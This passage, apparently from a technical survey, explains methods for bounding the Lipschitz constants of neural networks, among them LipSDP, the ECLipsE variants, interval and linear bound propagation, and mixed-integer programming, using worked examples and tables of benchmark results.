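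Kuang and colleagues use functions of the same form as $f$ to show how much restricting the activation function's slope can tighten the bound. If we know only that the slope lies between $-1$ and $1$, the best possible bound for $f$ is $3 + 2 = 5$, the same value rescaling gave. If the slope lies between $0$ and $1$, the best bound is $3$. If the slope is always exactly $1$, the two units partly cancel everywhere and the Lipschitz constant is $3 - 2 = 1$.

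Part of this gain is available at almost no cost. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) describes loop transformation, which splits each activation function into a linear part and a remainder with gentler slopes. ReLU splits into $v/2 + |v|/2$, and $f$ becomes

$$f(x) = \frac{3x - 2x}{2} + \frac{|3x| - |2x|}{2}.$$

The linear part has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, because the two units cancel in it. The remainder has slopes of $\pm 1/2$, so its Lipschitz constant is at most half the product bound, which is 2.55. Adding the two gives a total bound of $0.5 + 2.55 = 3.05$, or exactly 3 with the best scales.

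### LipSDP with one hidden layer

LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, adds up the slope inequalities of all the units, each with its own weight, until the sum proves a Lipschitz bound. For $f$ the whole proof fits on one line. Let $a$ be the change in the input and $p$ and $q$ the changes in the outputs of the two units. Then

$$9a^2 - (p - q)^2 = 2p(3a - p) + 3q(2a - q) + (3a - p - q)^2 + q^2.$$

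The inputs to the two units change by $3a$ and $2a$, so the slope inequality makes the first two terms on the right nonnegative. The other two terms are squares, so the left side is never negative, and the change in the network's output, $p - q$, is at most $3|a|$.

To find such a proof for a network with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, LipSDP gives each hidden unit a multiplier $t_i \ge 0$ and requires

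$$L^2\|\Delta x\|^2 - \|W_2 \Delta z\|^2 - 2\sum_i t_i\,\Delta z_i(\Delta v_i - \Delta z_i) \ge 0$$

for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$, with $\Delta v = W_1 \Delta x$. The sum is nonnegative in any real network, so the requirement forces $\|W_2\Delta z\| \le L\|\Delta x\|$. In the proof for $f$, the multipliers are 1 and $3/2$. With the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix $T$, the same requirement reads

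$$\begin{pmatrix} L^2 I & -W_1^\top T \\ -T W_1 & 2T - W_2^\top W_2 \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

The symbol $\succeq 0$ means that the matrix is positive semidefinite, that is, its quadratic expression is never negative. Because $L^2$ and the multipliers enter the matrix linearly, finding the smallest feasible $L^2$ is a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve in polynomial time. The square root of the answer is the Lipschitz bound.

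For $f$ the smallest feasible $L^2$ is 9, which gives a bound of 3, although the true constant is 1. The difference comes from the biases, which cancel when LipSDP subtracts what a unit receives at one input from what it receives at the other. The matrix inequality is thus the same for $f$ and for

$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 4).$$

Between 0 and 2, only the first unit of $g$ is active, and $g$ has slope 3. Any bound that holds for both functions must be at least 3, so LipSDP's bound is exact for the worst choice of biases.

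With more inputs and outputs, LipSDP can be loose even for the worst biases. For one hidden layer, SeqLip's full search finds the worst pattern exactly, but the NP-hardness proof in the previous section implies that no polynomial-time method can always match it unless P = NP. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) still describes LipSDP's bounds as the least conservative that a polynomial-time method can guarantee.

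Sharing one multiplier across a layer makes the program smaller but weakens the bound. For $f$, the bound rises only from 3 to 3.05, the same value that loop transformation gives without rescaling. But suppose we multiply the first unit's incoming weight by 1000 and divide its outgoing weight by 1000, which leaves the function unchanged. A shared multiplier then gives a bound of about 1,500, while separate multipliers still give 3. Kuang and colleagues note that no such rescaling affects the version with one multiplier per unit.

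Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a version that links pairs of units. It assumes that the difference between two units' outputs also obeys the slope restriction, which isn't always true. Suppose a change in the network's input raises both units' inputs by 1, while one unit stays on and the other stays off. The difference between their inputs doesn't change, but the difference between their outputs changes by 1. Bounds from this version can therefore be too low, and Xu and Sivaranjani treat only the versions with one multiplier per unit or per layer as valid.

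### Splitting the large problem

LipSDP puts every layer of a network into one matrix. For a network with 100 hidden layers of 100 units, that matrix has more than 10,000 rows, and the solver has to solve for 10,000 multipliers at once.

Most of that matrix is zero, because each layer interacts only with the layers next to it. Chordal decomposition, which Xue, Lindemann and colleagues applied to LipSDP in 2022, uses this pattern. A matrix of this shape is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of smaller positive semidefinite matrices that each cover two neighbouring layers. In the example, each smaller matrix has about 200 rows. The split loses no accuracy, but the small problems share blocks that have to add up correctly, so the solver still has to solve them together.

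Xu and Sivaranjani's method, ECLipsE, removes this last link and works through the network one layer at a time. To see how, divide the LipSDP inequality by $L^2$ and write $\Lambda$ for the diagonal matrix of the new multipliers, $t_i/L^2$. For the first hidden layer, completing the square gives

$$\|\Delta x\|^2 \ge \Delta z^\top P_1\, \Delta z, \qquad P_1 = 2\Lambda - \Lambda W_1 W_1^\top \Lambda.$$

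If the input moves by at most 1, the first layer's output change therefore stays inside an ellipsoid described by $P_1$. The next layer repeats the calculation starting from this ellipsoid:

$$P_k = 2\Lambda_k - \Lambda_k W_k P_{k-1}^{-1} W_k^\top \Lambda_k.$$

After the last hidden layer, the squared Lipschitz bound is the largest eigenvalue of $W P^{-1} W^\top$, where $W$ is the output layer's matrix and $P$ is the last of the matrices $P_k$.

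The product bound also passes information from layer to layer, but only the radius of a ball. For the pair of misaligned layers from the previous section, it passes on a disc of radius 2, which the second layer can stretch to radius 4. With multipliers of $1/4$ and 100, $P_1$ instead describes an ellipse with half-axes 2 and 0.1, which the second layer turns into a disc of radius 0.2. The resulting bound, 0.2, is the exact Lipschitz constant.

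Xu and Sivaranjani prove that passing matrices forward is equivalent to the full LipSDP inequality. ECLipsE's bound can still be looser than LipSDP's because of how it chooses the multipliers. It chooses them one layer at a time, by solving a small semidefinite program that includes the next weight matrix but no later ones. Multipliers that suit the next layer may be poor for the network as a whole. For $f$ there are no later layers, so ECLipsE finds the same bound as LipSDP, 3.

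In Xu and Sivaranjani's experiments, their algorithms ran up to several thousand times faster than existing methods on deeper networks, with bounds close to the existing ones or tighter. The tighter bounds must be relative to variants of LipSDP that need less computation. ECLipsE can't give a smaller bound than the optimum of the full program with one multiplier per unit, because that program can also choose any set of multipliers that ECLipsE can.

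Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, kept the large problem but solved it differently. Their method, LipDiff, turns the matrix inequality into an optimisation over the matrix's extreme eigenvalue, which can be run in standard deep learning tools such as PyTorch. Software can estimate the eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the matrix, which takes far less memory than a general semidefinite solver. They designed LipDiff for networks as large as those used on ImageNet, which are far larger than the MNIST networks common in this field. Syed and Hu, one of whom worked on LipDiff, still consider LipSDP-based methods generally much less scalable than the product bound.

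### Bounds that need no solver

Any multipliers that satisfy the LipSDP inequality give a valid bound, so a formula for the multipliers can replace the solver. One such choice gives the product bound. For $f$, this choice sets both of the divided multipliers to $1/13$ and $L^2$ to 26, but with these multipliers the inequality already holds at $L^2 = 13.5$.

ECLipsE-Fast, the second algorithm of Xu and Sivaranjani, computes this smaller value. At each layer it gives all units the same multiplier, one divided by the largest eigenvalue of $W_k P_{k-1}^{-1} W_k^\top$, and then passes the matrix forward as before. Its bound for $f$ is $\sqrt{13.5}$, or about 3.67. The algorithm needs only one spectral norm calculation per layer, and its bound never exceeds the product bound. But sharing one multiplier can make the bound much looser. For the misaligned pair, ECLipsE-Fast gives 2.83, while separate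 multipliers give 0.2.

Syed and Hu derived further formulas for the same recursion. One multiplies ECLipsE-Fast's choice by a number $c$ between 0 and 2. Another, ECLipsE-GC, gives each unit its own multiplier, $c$ divided by the sum of absolute values in that unit's row of $W_k P_{k-1}^{-1} W_k^\top$. For $f$ this matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 6 \\ 6 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

with row sums 15 and 10. Taking $c = 5/3$ gives multipliers of $1/9$ and $1/6$, which are exactly the ones in the LipSDP proof. ECLipsE-GC therefore gets the bound of 3 without a solver.

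Finding the right $c$ takes some searching, since Syed and Hu know no rule for choosing it in advance. They suggest trying a grid of values in each formula and keeping the smallest bound. This is sound, because every value tried gives a valid bound. They compared their four formulas with ECLipsE-Fast on trained MNIST classifiers and on random networks with 100 units per layer:

| Network | ECLipsE-Fast | Best of the new bounds | Reduction |
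|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three layers, 100 units each | 18.79 | 17.32 | 8% |
| MNIST, three layers, 200 units each | 19.66 | 19.04 | 3% |
| MNIST, three layers, 400 units each | 19.92 | 18.92 | 5% |
| Random weights, 50 layers | 39.53 | 37.43 | 5% |
| Random weights, 100 layers | 74.57 | 67.64 | 9% |

The gains are small, and no formula gives the smallest bounds on every network. ECLipsE-GC gave the smallest bounds on the random networks but larger bounds than ECLipsE-Fast on the MNIST networks with 200 or more units per layer. Setting $c$ to 1.3 in the simplest formula lowered the bounds on the MNIST networks but raised them on the deep random ones. ECLipsE-GC ran faster than ECLipsE-Fast on 100-layer networks with 80 to 160 units per layer, because it replaces a singular value calculation with sums. The comparison leaves out LipSDP's optimum, so it doesn't show how much further a solver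 could lower these bounds.

### How much of the gain comes from rescaling

To see how far optimal rescaling alone would go, Kuang and colleagues applied it to the small MNIST classifier from the previous section, which has two hidden layers of 100 units:

| Method | Lipschitz bound | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 | not reported |
| Product bound after optimal rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
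| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

They expected LipSDP to take several times longer than ECLipsE, even though the network has only 200 hidden units.

They conclude that rescaling accounts for more than half of the improvement, since it lowers the bound by 4.84 and ECLipsE lowers it by 8.90. The share is smaller for the certified radius, which, for a given margin, grows by 22% with rescaling and 50% with ECLipsE. The test covers one small network, and ECLipsE's running time depends on the solver and its settings, which were strict here. But Xu and Sivaranjani co-wrote the paper, so it seems unlikely that the comparison is unfair to ECLipsE. Kuang and colleagues add, without giving figures, that the gap between rescaling and the semidefinite methods almost disappears in some other cases, such as networks trained with an adaptive optimiser.

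The way ECLipsE computes its bound also avoids a possible soundness problem. Semidefinite solvers stop at an approximate answer, which may violate the inequality slightly. ECLipsE takes the multipliers from the solver but calculates the final bound directly from the matrices those multipliers produce. As long as these matrices are positive definite, the bound is valid even if the multipliers aren't optimal.

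### Biases and patterns that never occur

The semidefinite methods correct for misaligned directions and bad scales, but they do not account for biases or exclude activation patterns that no input produces. For the two-unit chain with a dead unit from the previous section, LipSDP gives the same $10^6$ as the product bound because it ignores the biases, and with other biases both units could be on at once. Kuang and colleagues' theorems on biases imply that the resulting overestimate can grow in proportion to a layer's width.

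Repeating $f$ shows how the slack compounds with depth. Since $f$ is ReLU in another form, feeding its output back through $f$ changes nothing, and a chain of ten copies still has a true constant of 1. The product bound for the chain is about 11.9 million, and optimal rescaling lowers it to about 9.8 million. LipSDP gives $3^{10}$, or 59,049, which is about 200 times smaller than the product bound but still too loose for a useful certificate.

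In October 2026, Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler proposed a method in *Lipschitz Bounds for Neural Networks Using a Two-Copy Linear Fractional Transformation*. Kuang and colleagues describe it as an exponential-time algorithm around a semidefinite program, meant to reduce some of these weaknesses. A Lipschitz inequality compares two runs of the same network. LipSDP keeps only the differences between the runs, so the biases cancel. Judging by its title, the new method probably keeps the values from both runs, which would allow it to retain the biases and rule out impossible patterns. For $f$, it would then have only two cases to consider, both units off with slope 0 and both on with slope 1, and the bound would be 1. But in a general network the number of cases can double with every unit, so an exponential-time method is unlikely to be practical for large networks.

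Restricting the inputs can tighten the bound with less computation. If every input to $f$ is known to be positive, both units have a slope of exactly 1, and the LipSDP inequality with these slopes gives the true constant of 1. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) extends the layer-by-layer method by giving each unit its own slope limits, which depend on the region the inputs come from.

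## Local bounds and passing sets of inputs through the layers

On a small region of inputs, many ReLU units stay either on or off throughout. Suppose a unit in the first layer receives 0.8 at the centre of a ball of inputs, and its weight vector has Euclidean norm 2. Within a radius of 0.1, it receives between 0.6 and 1.0, so it stays on and its slope is 1. Within a radius of 0.5, it receives between $-0.2$ and 1.8, so its slope may be 0 or 1. If every unit in a network stays on or off throughout a region, the network is a linear function plus a constant there, and its local Lipschitz constant is the norm of a single matrix product.

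The values a unit in the tenth layer can receive depend on the nine layers before it, so bound propagation works layer by layer, computing a region that contains every value each layer can take on the chosen inputs. If the predicted class scores higher than every other class throughout the final region, the prediction is certified for all of those inputs. The regions for the hidden layers show which activation slopes are fixed across the inputs, and this information gives a local Lipschitz bound.

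### Interval bound propagation

The simplest method tracks only a lower and an upper limit for each unit. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) describes these limits as a box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains each layer's values. If the inputs to a linear layer $Wx + b$ have centre $c$ and half-widths $r$, the outputs have centre $Wc + b$ and half-widths $|W|r$, where $|W|$ is the matrix of absolute values of the entries of $W$. For ReLU, the method applies the function to both limits. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

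Take the function from the previous section, $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$, for inputs between $-1$ and $1$. The two units receive values in $[-3, 3]$ and $[-2, 2]$, and they output values in $[0, 3]$ and $[0, 2]$. Subtracting the second output interval from the first gives interval bounds on $f$ of $[0 - 2, 3 - 0] = [-2, 3]$, but the true range is $[0, 1]$.

Interval bounds can be loose even when the slopes are fixed. For inputs between 1 and 3, both units are always on and $f(x) = x$, but the interval bounds are $[3 - 6,\ 9 - 2] = [-3, 7]$. The box includes the case where the first unit is at its highest and the second is at its lowest, which can't happen because both depend on the same $x$.

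The same problem arises when comparing two class scores, because they share all their hidden units. Subtracting the last layer's two rows of weights before bounding the difference avoids some of the loss.

### How boxes grow

Consider a layer that rotates two coordinates by 45°, and start with a square of half-width 1 centred at zero. The rotation turns the square into a diamond whose corners lie at distance $\sqrt{2}$ along the axes. The smallest box around this diamond has half-width $\sqrt{2}$. The next layer rotates the box, not the diamond, so the half-width becomes 2. After 20 layers, it is

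$$(\sqrt{2})^{20} = 2^{10} = 1024.$$

But 20 rotations of 45° add up to two and a half full turns, which take the original square back to itself. The final box is therefore 1,024 times too wide, even though every step used the smallest possible box.

Interval propagation through $K$ linear layers computes the half-widths $|W_K| \cdots |W_1|\,r$, whereas the true half-widths are $|W_K \cdots W_1|\,r$. Taking absolute values at every layer prevents positive and negative terms from cancelling.

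Using a disc instead of a box avoids the problem in this example. A disc of radius $\sqrt{2}$ contains the starting square, and rotation leaves the disc unchanged. The Euclidean product bound for these 20 layers is therefore 1, which is the exact constant. Boxes work better for the pair of misaligned layers with entries 2 and 0.1, where they are exact and the Euclidean product bound is 20 times too large.

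### Linear bound propagation

Zhang and colleagues developed CROWN, which keeps more of the relationship between units. It encloses each unit's activation function between two straight lines, chosen separately for each unit, and carries the resulting linear expressions back to the input. It replaces the input with its range only at the end.

The upper line for a ReLU unit with inputs between $-3$ and $3$ runs from $(-3, 0)$ to $(3, 3)$, which gives

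$$\mathrm{ReLU}(3x) \le \tfrac{1}{2}(3x) + 1.5.$$

For the lower line there is a choice. Any line through zero with a slope $a$ between 0 and 1 stays below ReLU, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) \ge 2ax$. Subtracting gives an upper bound on $f$:

$$f(x) \le 1.5x + 1.5 - 2ax.$$

On $[-1, 1]$ the right side is at most 3 for $a = 0$ and at most 2 for $a = 1$. With $a = 0.75$ the terms in $x$ cancel and the bound is 1.5. The same steps give a best lower bound of $-1$. Linear bound propagation narrows the bounds on $f$ from $[-2, 3]$ to $[-1, 1.5]$.

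If the inputs lie between 1 and 3, both units are on, so no lines are needed and the expression $3x - 2x$ gives the exact range. For the chain of 20 rotations, the method multiplies the signed matrices together before taking any absolute values, so it recovers the original square.

Interval propagation is the special case in which all the lines are horizontal (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*).

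### What relaxing one unit at a time cannot achieve

The bound of 1.5 is still above the true maximum of 1, and no other choice of lines would lower it. For a unit whose input ranges from $-3$ to $3$, the tightest convex region around the graph of ReLU is a triangle with corners at $(-3, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(3, 3)$. At $x = 0$, this triangle allows the first unit to output 1.5, and the second unit's triangle allows an output of 0. Any method that encloses each unit in its own convex region must therefore allow $f(0) = 1.5$.

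Treating the two units jointly removes the error here. Their outputs lie only on the points $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ and the segments between them, so even the convex hull of these points keeps $f$ between 0 and 1. Joint treatment is harder for larger groups, because $k$ units can have up to $2^k$ on/off patterns.

Interval bounds have a stricter limit, which depends on the shape of the function. If a network with a single input and one hidden layer of ReLU units has a lower output somewhere inside an interval than at both ends, the interval upper bound is too high, whatever the weights. The bound adds the maximum of each hidden unit's contribution to the output, so it is exact only if one input maximizes every contribution. Each contribution either never falls or never rises as $x$ increases, so each would have to be flat or rising before that input and flat or falling after it.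 Their sum would do the same, so the output could not dip inside the interval.

The absolute value function is an example. Written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, it has interval bounds $[0, 2]$ on $[-1, 1]$, twice as wide as its true range. A second hidden layer can help. The expression

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\big)$$

equals $|x|$ on the same interval, and its interval bounds there are exactly $[0, 1]$. But on $[-0.5, 0.5]$ they are still $[0, 1]$, although $|x|$ never exceeds 0.5. How loose the bounds are depends on how the network computes the function, as well as on the function itself.

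### Why loose bounds can train better networks

Because of this dependence, training can tighten interval bounds. If the training loss includes the worst scores that the intervals allow, gradient descent tends to lead to weights that keep the intervals from being too loose. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* describes a version in which training begins with the ordinary loss alone. The weight of the interval loss then rises gradually to one half, and the perturbation radius grows from a small initial value. This gradual schedule makes training slow.

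Training with looser relaxations, such as intervals, can produce better networks than training with tighter ones. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) reports that interval training beat all the other methods in its comparison by a significant margin, except on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 2/255. The advantage held even for networks of the same size. The paper used intervals only for training and measured the final verified error with mixed-integer and linear programs, which are much tighter.

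The speed of interval training explains part of the result, since it allows training on larger networks. On a small MNIST network, an epoch took 3.5 seconds with interval training, 1.5 seconds with standard training and 8.5 seconds with training on attacked images. But speed can't explain the advantage of interval training on networks of the same size.

One possible reason is that tighter bounds can jump when the weights change slightly. A common rule for the lower line in linear bound propagation sets the slope $a$ to 1 if the unit's range extends further above zero than below it, and to 0 otherwise. For $f$, this rule gives an upper bound of 2.97 on $[-1, 0.99]$ and 2.00 on $[-1, 1.01]$. During training, a small change in a weight or bias can push a unit's range across the same threshold, and the gradient does not reflect the resulting jump. Interval bounds change continuously with the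 weights.

### From ranges to a local Lipschitz constant

Shi and colleagues use bound propagation to bound slopes instead of scores. They work with the Jacobian, the product of weight and slope matrices that describes a ReLU network near one input:

$$J = W_n \Delta_{n-1} W_{n-1} \cdots \Delta_1 W_1.$$

Here $\Delta_i$ holds the slopes in layer $i$, and the local Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of $J$ on the region. ReLU has a corner at zero, so its slope there can be any value between 0 and 1.

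The method first runs bound propagation forwards to find each unit's range. Units with a positive range have slope 1, units with a negative range have slope 0, and the rest have an unknown slope between 0 and 1. It then works backwards from the last matrix, $W_n$, bounding each partial product.

The difficult step is multiplying an unknown slope by an entry of the partial product that is itself uncertain. Suppose that entry, $p$, lies between $-1.5$ and $1.5$. After multiplication by a slope between 0 and 1, the result lies between $\min(p, 0)$ and $\max(p, 0)$. An older method, RecurJac, encloses this in the interval $[-1.5, 1.5]$ whatever $p$ is. Shi and colleagues instead use the lines

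$$0.5p - 0.75 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.5p + 0.75,$$

which are half as far apart. They prove that no other pair of lines is tighter at any point in between. Since the upper limit $\max(p, 0)$ is just ReLU applied to $p$, existing software for linear bound propagation can handle it.

They measured the constant in the $\ell_\infty$ norm around the first 100 test images of three datasets. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

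| Network | Product bound | Interval relaxation (RecurJac) | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers, convolutional | 1.7 million | 79,275 | 18,638 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million |
| TinyImageNet, 4 layers, convolutional | 1.5 million | 24,032 | 4,557 |
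| TinyImageNet, 6 layers, convolutional | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 |

The linear relaxation lowers the product bound by a factor of about 5 in the first row and almost 3,500 in the last, where it took 137 seconds. A bound of 25,096 is still too large for a useful certificate. With a margin of 10, it certifies a change of only 0.0002 per pixel, about a twentieth of one brightness step. The table has no lower bounds, so it doesn't show how far the relaxed bounds are above the true values.

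Bounds on the individual entries of $J$ also show when an output can only rise with an input. For a network that predicts income, Shi and colleagues proved that the predicted confidence in a high income rises with weekly working hours for 98 of 100 people. RecurJac's looser bounds were enough to prove this for 95.

### Splitting cases and exact methods

If a unit's slope is unknown, we can consider the unit on and off separately. Take $f$ on $[-1, 1]$. If the first unit is off, then $x \le 0$, the second unit is off too, and $f(x) = 0$. If the first unit is on, then $x \ge 0$, the second unit is on too, and $f(x) = x$. Together, the two cases give the exact range, $[0, 1]$, and the exact local Lipschitz constant, 1, whereas the Jacobian bound without splitting is 3.

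Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly. It takes the case with the loosest bound, splits it on one undecided unit and recomputes the bounds for both halves. The largest bound among the remaining cases is valid at every stage, so the procedure can stop at any time. With about a minute per image, Shi and colleagues lowered the bound from 688 to 397 for the fully connected MNIST network, but only from 5,473 to 5,459 for the convolutional one.

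Mixed-integer programming gives the solver the whole problem at once. Each undecided unit gets a variable $s$ that must be 0 or 1. If the unit's input $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, its output $h$ must satisfy

$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge z, \quad h \le us, \quad h \le z - l(1 - s).$$

Setting $s = 1$ forces $h = z$, and setting $s = 0$ forces $h = 0$. If $s$ can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe the triangle again. The solver starts with such a relaxation and splits it into cases to make each $s$ either 0 or 1, so its running time can grow exponentially with the number of undecided units.

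In Shi and colleagues' tests, LipMIP, an exact method of this kind, took 16 seconds on a small network with 32 units per hidden layer. It found a local constant of 12.13, and linear bound propagation without splitting gave an upper bound of 12.28. With 64 units per layer, LipMIP ran out of time after 1,000 seconds. It had reached an upper bound of 102.64, which was worse than the product bound of 33.02. Linear propagation with splitting gave 16.30 in 14 seconds.

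*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes Shi and colleagues' method as nearly as tight as mixed-integer programming. The comparison with 32 units supports this, but the larger networks had no exact value to compare with.

In more recent tests, Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, gave each method 60 seconds on untrained networks with 64 units per layer. LipMIP handled up to three hidden layers (192 units), and LipSDP, the semidefinite method from the previous section, handled up to nine (576 units). Sampling reached 704 units, but it gives only lower bounds. LipMIP handled somewhat larger networks than in the earlier tests, despite having less time, probably because difficulty depends on the weights, the region and the number of undecided units as well as on size. Nazarov and colleagues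 note that even the best current implementations, exact or semidefinite, handle far smaller networks than many applications use.

### Narrowing the slope limits layer by layer

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* combines local ranges with the semidefinite approach. It uses the matrix that ECLipsE passes from layer to layer to compute a separate Lipschitz bound for each unit in the next layer. If the region is a ball of radius $r$ and a unit has Lipschitz bound $L_i$, the unit's input stays within $rL_i$ of its value at the centre. The method then uses the smallest and largest slopes of the activation function on that range as the unit's new slope limits, updates the matrix and moves to the next layer.

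At the centre of a ball around $x = 1$, the two units of $f$ receive inputs of 3 and 2, which have Lipschitz bounds of 3 and 2. If the radius is below 1, both units stay on throughout the ball and the method gives the true constant, 1. Above that radius, the method can't determine either slope, and the bound is 3 again.

The reasoning uses slope limits to find ranges and ranges to find slope limits, but it isn't circular, because the first layer's Lipschitz bounds are the lengths of its rows of weights, which don't depend on any slope. These bounds give valid ranges for the first layer, which give valid slope limits, which give valid Lipschitz bounds for the second layer. One explicit formula in the paper would break this chain. For the hyperbolic tangent, it uses the slope at the end of the range nearer to zero as the steepest, which is wrong if zero lies inside the range. For the range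 $[-1, 2]$, the formula gives 0.42, but the steepest slope is 1, at zero. The paper's general rule avoids this error because it searches the whole range.

The paper tests the method on random networks with 128 units per layer and leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU with a small positive slope for negative inputs. The table gives the bounds from the method's most accurate version. The last row gives the slope at the centre, and any valid bound must be at least this large.

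| Radius of the region | 5 layers | 30 layers | 60 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound (any radius) | 67.0 | $3.1 \times 10^{10}$ | $4.3 \times 10^{21}$ |
| 5 | 12.2 | $1.8 \times 10^{6}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 1 | 9.18 | $9.4 \times 10^{5}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | $8.5 \times 10^{4}$ | $9.3 \times 10^{11}$ |
| 0.04 | 0.946 | 0.0090 | $2.9 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 0.008 | 0.304 | 0.0021 | $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
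| 0.0016 | 0.235 | 0.0022 | $6.3 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Slope at the centre | 0.235 | 0.0015 | $6.3 \times 10^{-6}$ |

In the deep networks, the bound collapses between radius 0.2 and radius 0.04, by a factor of about 9 million for 30 layers. A wide range in an early layer leaves slopes undecided, which makes the later ranges wider and leaves still more slopes undecided. Once the region is small enough to fix most of the early slopes, this process stops. (The slight rise at the end of the 30-layer column does no harm, because a bound that holds within 0.008 also holds within 0.0016.)

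On larger regions, the method can give a looser bound than a global method does. For a random network with 20 layers of 20 units, its bound was 35.6 at radius 1, while LipSDP's global bound was 14.1. The method chooses its multipliers one layer at a time, which can loosen the bound more than the narrower slope limits tighten it. On larger random networks, its bounds were as much as 13 trillion times smaller than LipSDP's, but these were local bounds compared with global ones, and LipSDP had to split the networks into pieces of ten layers and multiply the results.

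A region of intermediate size gives the best certificate, because shrinking the region lowers the local bound but also limits the radius it can certify. On one MNIST image, the local bound for a trained network was 78.7 within radius 0.5, 74.4 within 0.0625, 58.1 within 0.031 and 44.6 within 0.016. With a margin of 3, the first bound certifies a radius of 0.027. The third would give 0.036, but it holds only up to 0.031, so the certified radius is 0.031. The smallest region caps the radius at 0.016. It is sound to try several regions and keep the largest certified radius. On a second MNIST network, trained to have small slopes, local bounds gave an average certified radius 6.14 times larger than the product bound.

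### When local bounds can be multiplied

Local bounds multiply like global ones, with one extra condition. Suppose $g$ has Lipschitz bound $L_1$ on a region $A$ and $f$ has Lipschitz bound $L_2$ on a region $B$. Then $L_1 L_2$ is a Lipschitz bound for $f(g(x))$ on $A$ if

$$g(x) \in B \quad \text{for every } x \in A.$$

Each layer's region must contain everything that the previous layer can output. Otherwise, the product of the local Lipschitz constants can be far too small. For example, let $g(x) = 3x$ and $f(y) = 1000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y - 2)$. On $[-1, 1]$, $g$ has constant 3 and $f$ has constant 0, because $f$ is flat below 2. The product is 0, which would mean that $f(g(x))$ never changes on $[-1, 1]$, but $f(g(0)) = 0$ and $f(g(1)) = f(3) = 1000$.

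The Lipschitz bound on $g$ is enough to find a region that contains its outputs. If the inputs lie within $r$ of a centre $x_0$, the outputs lie within $L_1 r$ of $g(x_0)$. In the example, this region is $[-3, 3]$. The Lipschitz constant of $f$ there is 1000, and the product of the two constants, 3000, is exact. When $g$ and $f$ are separate models, the bound on $f$ must likewise hold on a region that contains the outputs of $g$.

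If the bound on $f$ comes from its steepest slope, $B$ must also be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Nazarov and colleagues note that an earlier theorem on local Lipschitz constants omits this assumption, although its proof uses it. For example, a function might be 0 below $-1$, rise to 1 between $-1$ and $1$, and stay at 1 afterwards. Its slope is zero everywhere on the region made up of $[-3, -2]$ and $[2, 3]$, yet its value differs between the two intervals. Bound propagation normally uses boxes, balls and ellipsoids, which are all convex. The exact set of a layer's outputs may not be convex, and enclosing it in a convex region can add points where the function is steep but which no real input reaches.

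## Networks built so that the product bound is tight

The methods so far look for a better bound on a given network. Designers can also build the network so that the plain product bound is already good, usually by giving every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The product is then at most 1 at any depth, and the certified radius is the margin divided by $\sqrt{2}$, which can be computed from a single run of the network.

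The number 1 is a convention, since rescaling a classifier's scores leaves its certified radii unchanged. It is hard to get large margins from a network that may not stretch any change to its input. For example, suppose 50 layers act on two coordinates and alternately halve the first and the second. Each layer has a constant of exactly 1, so the product bound is 1, but together the layers shrink every change by a factor of $2^{25}$, or about 34 million. The certified radii would be valid but too small to be useful.

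A two-class classifier can use the sign of a single score $F$ to choose the class. If $F$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, then $|F(x)|$ is at most the distance from $x$ to the class boundary. Ideally the two are equal, which happens if $F$ changes at the full rate of 1 all the way to the boundary. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, which are designed to have this property, so their certified radius is the exact distance to the boundary.

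### Preserving the gradient norm

The gradient of a score at an input is the vector of its slopes along the input coordinates, and the gradient's norm is the steepest slope in any direction. Backpropagation computes the gradient layer by layer, starting from the score. A linear layer multiplies the gradient by $W^\top$, and a ReLU layer sets the entry of every inactive unit to zero. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the norm starts at 1 and can only stay the same or shrink. If it shrinks, the steepest slope at that input is below the product bound of 1.

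An orthogonal matrix, one with $W^\top W = I$, wastes nothing. All its singular values are 1, so it preserves the length of every vector and has no preferred direction that could fail to line up with the next layer. (A layer with fewer outputs than inputs can't preserve every input change. But if its rows are perpendicular and have length 1, it still preserves the norm of every gradient.)

ReLU loosens the product bound because it zeroes the gradient at units that are off. If half the units in each layer are off and the gradient is spread evenly over all the units, each ReLU layer divides the gradient's norm by $\sqrt{2}$, and 20 layers divide it by about 1,000. Training can avoid this by keeping the units that carry most of the gradient switched on, but then the network behaves more like a linear function.

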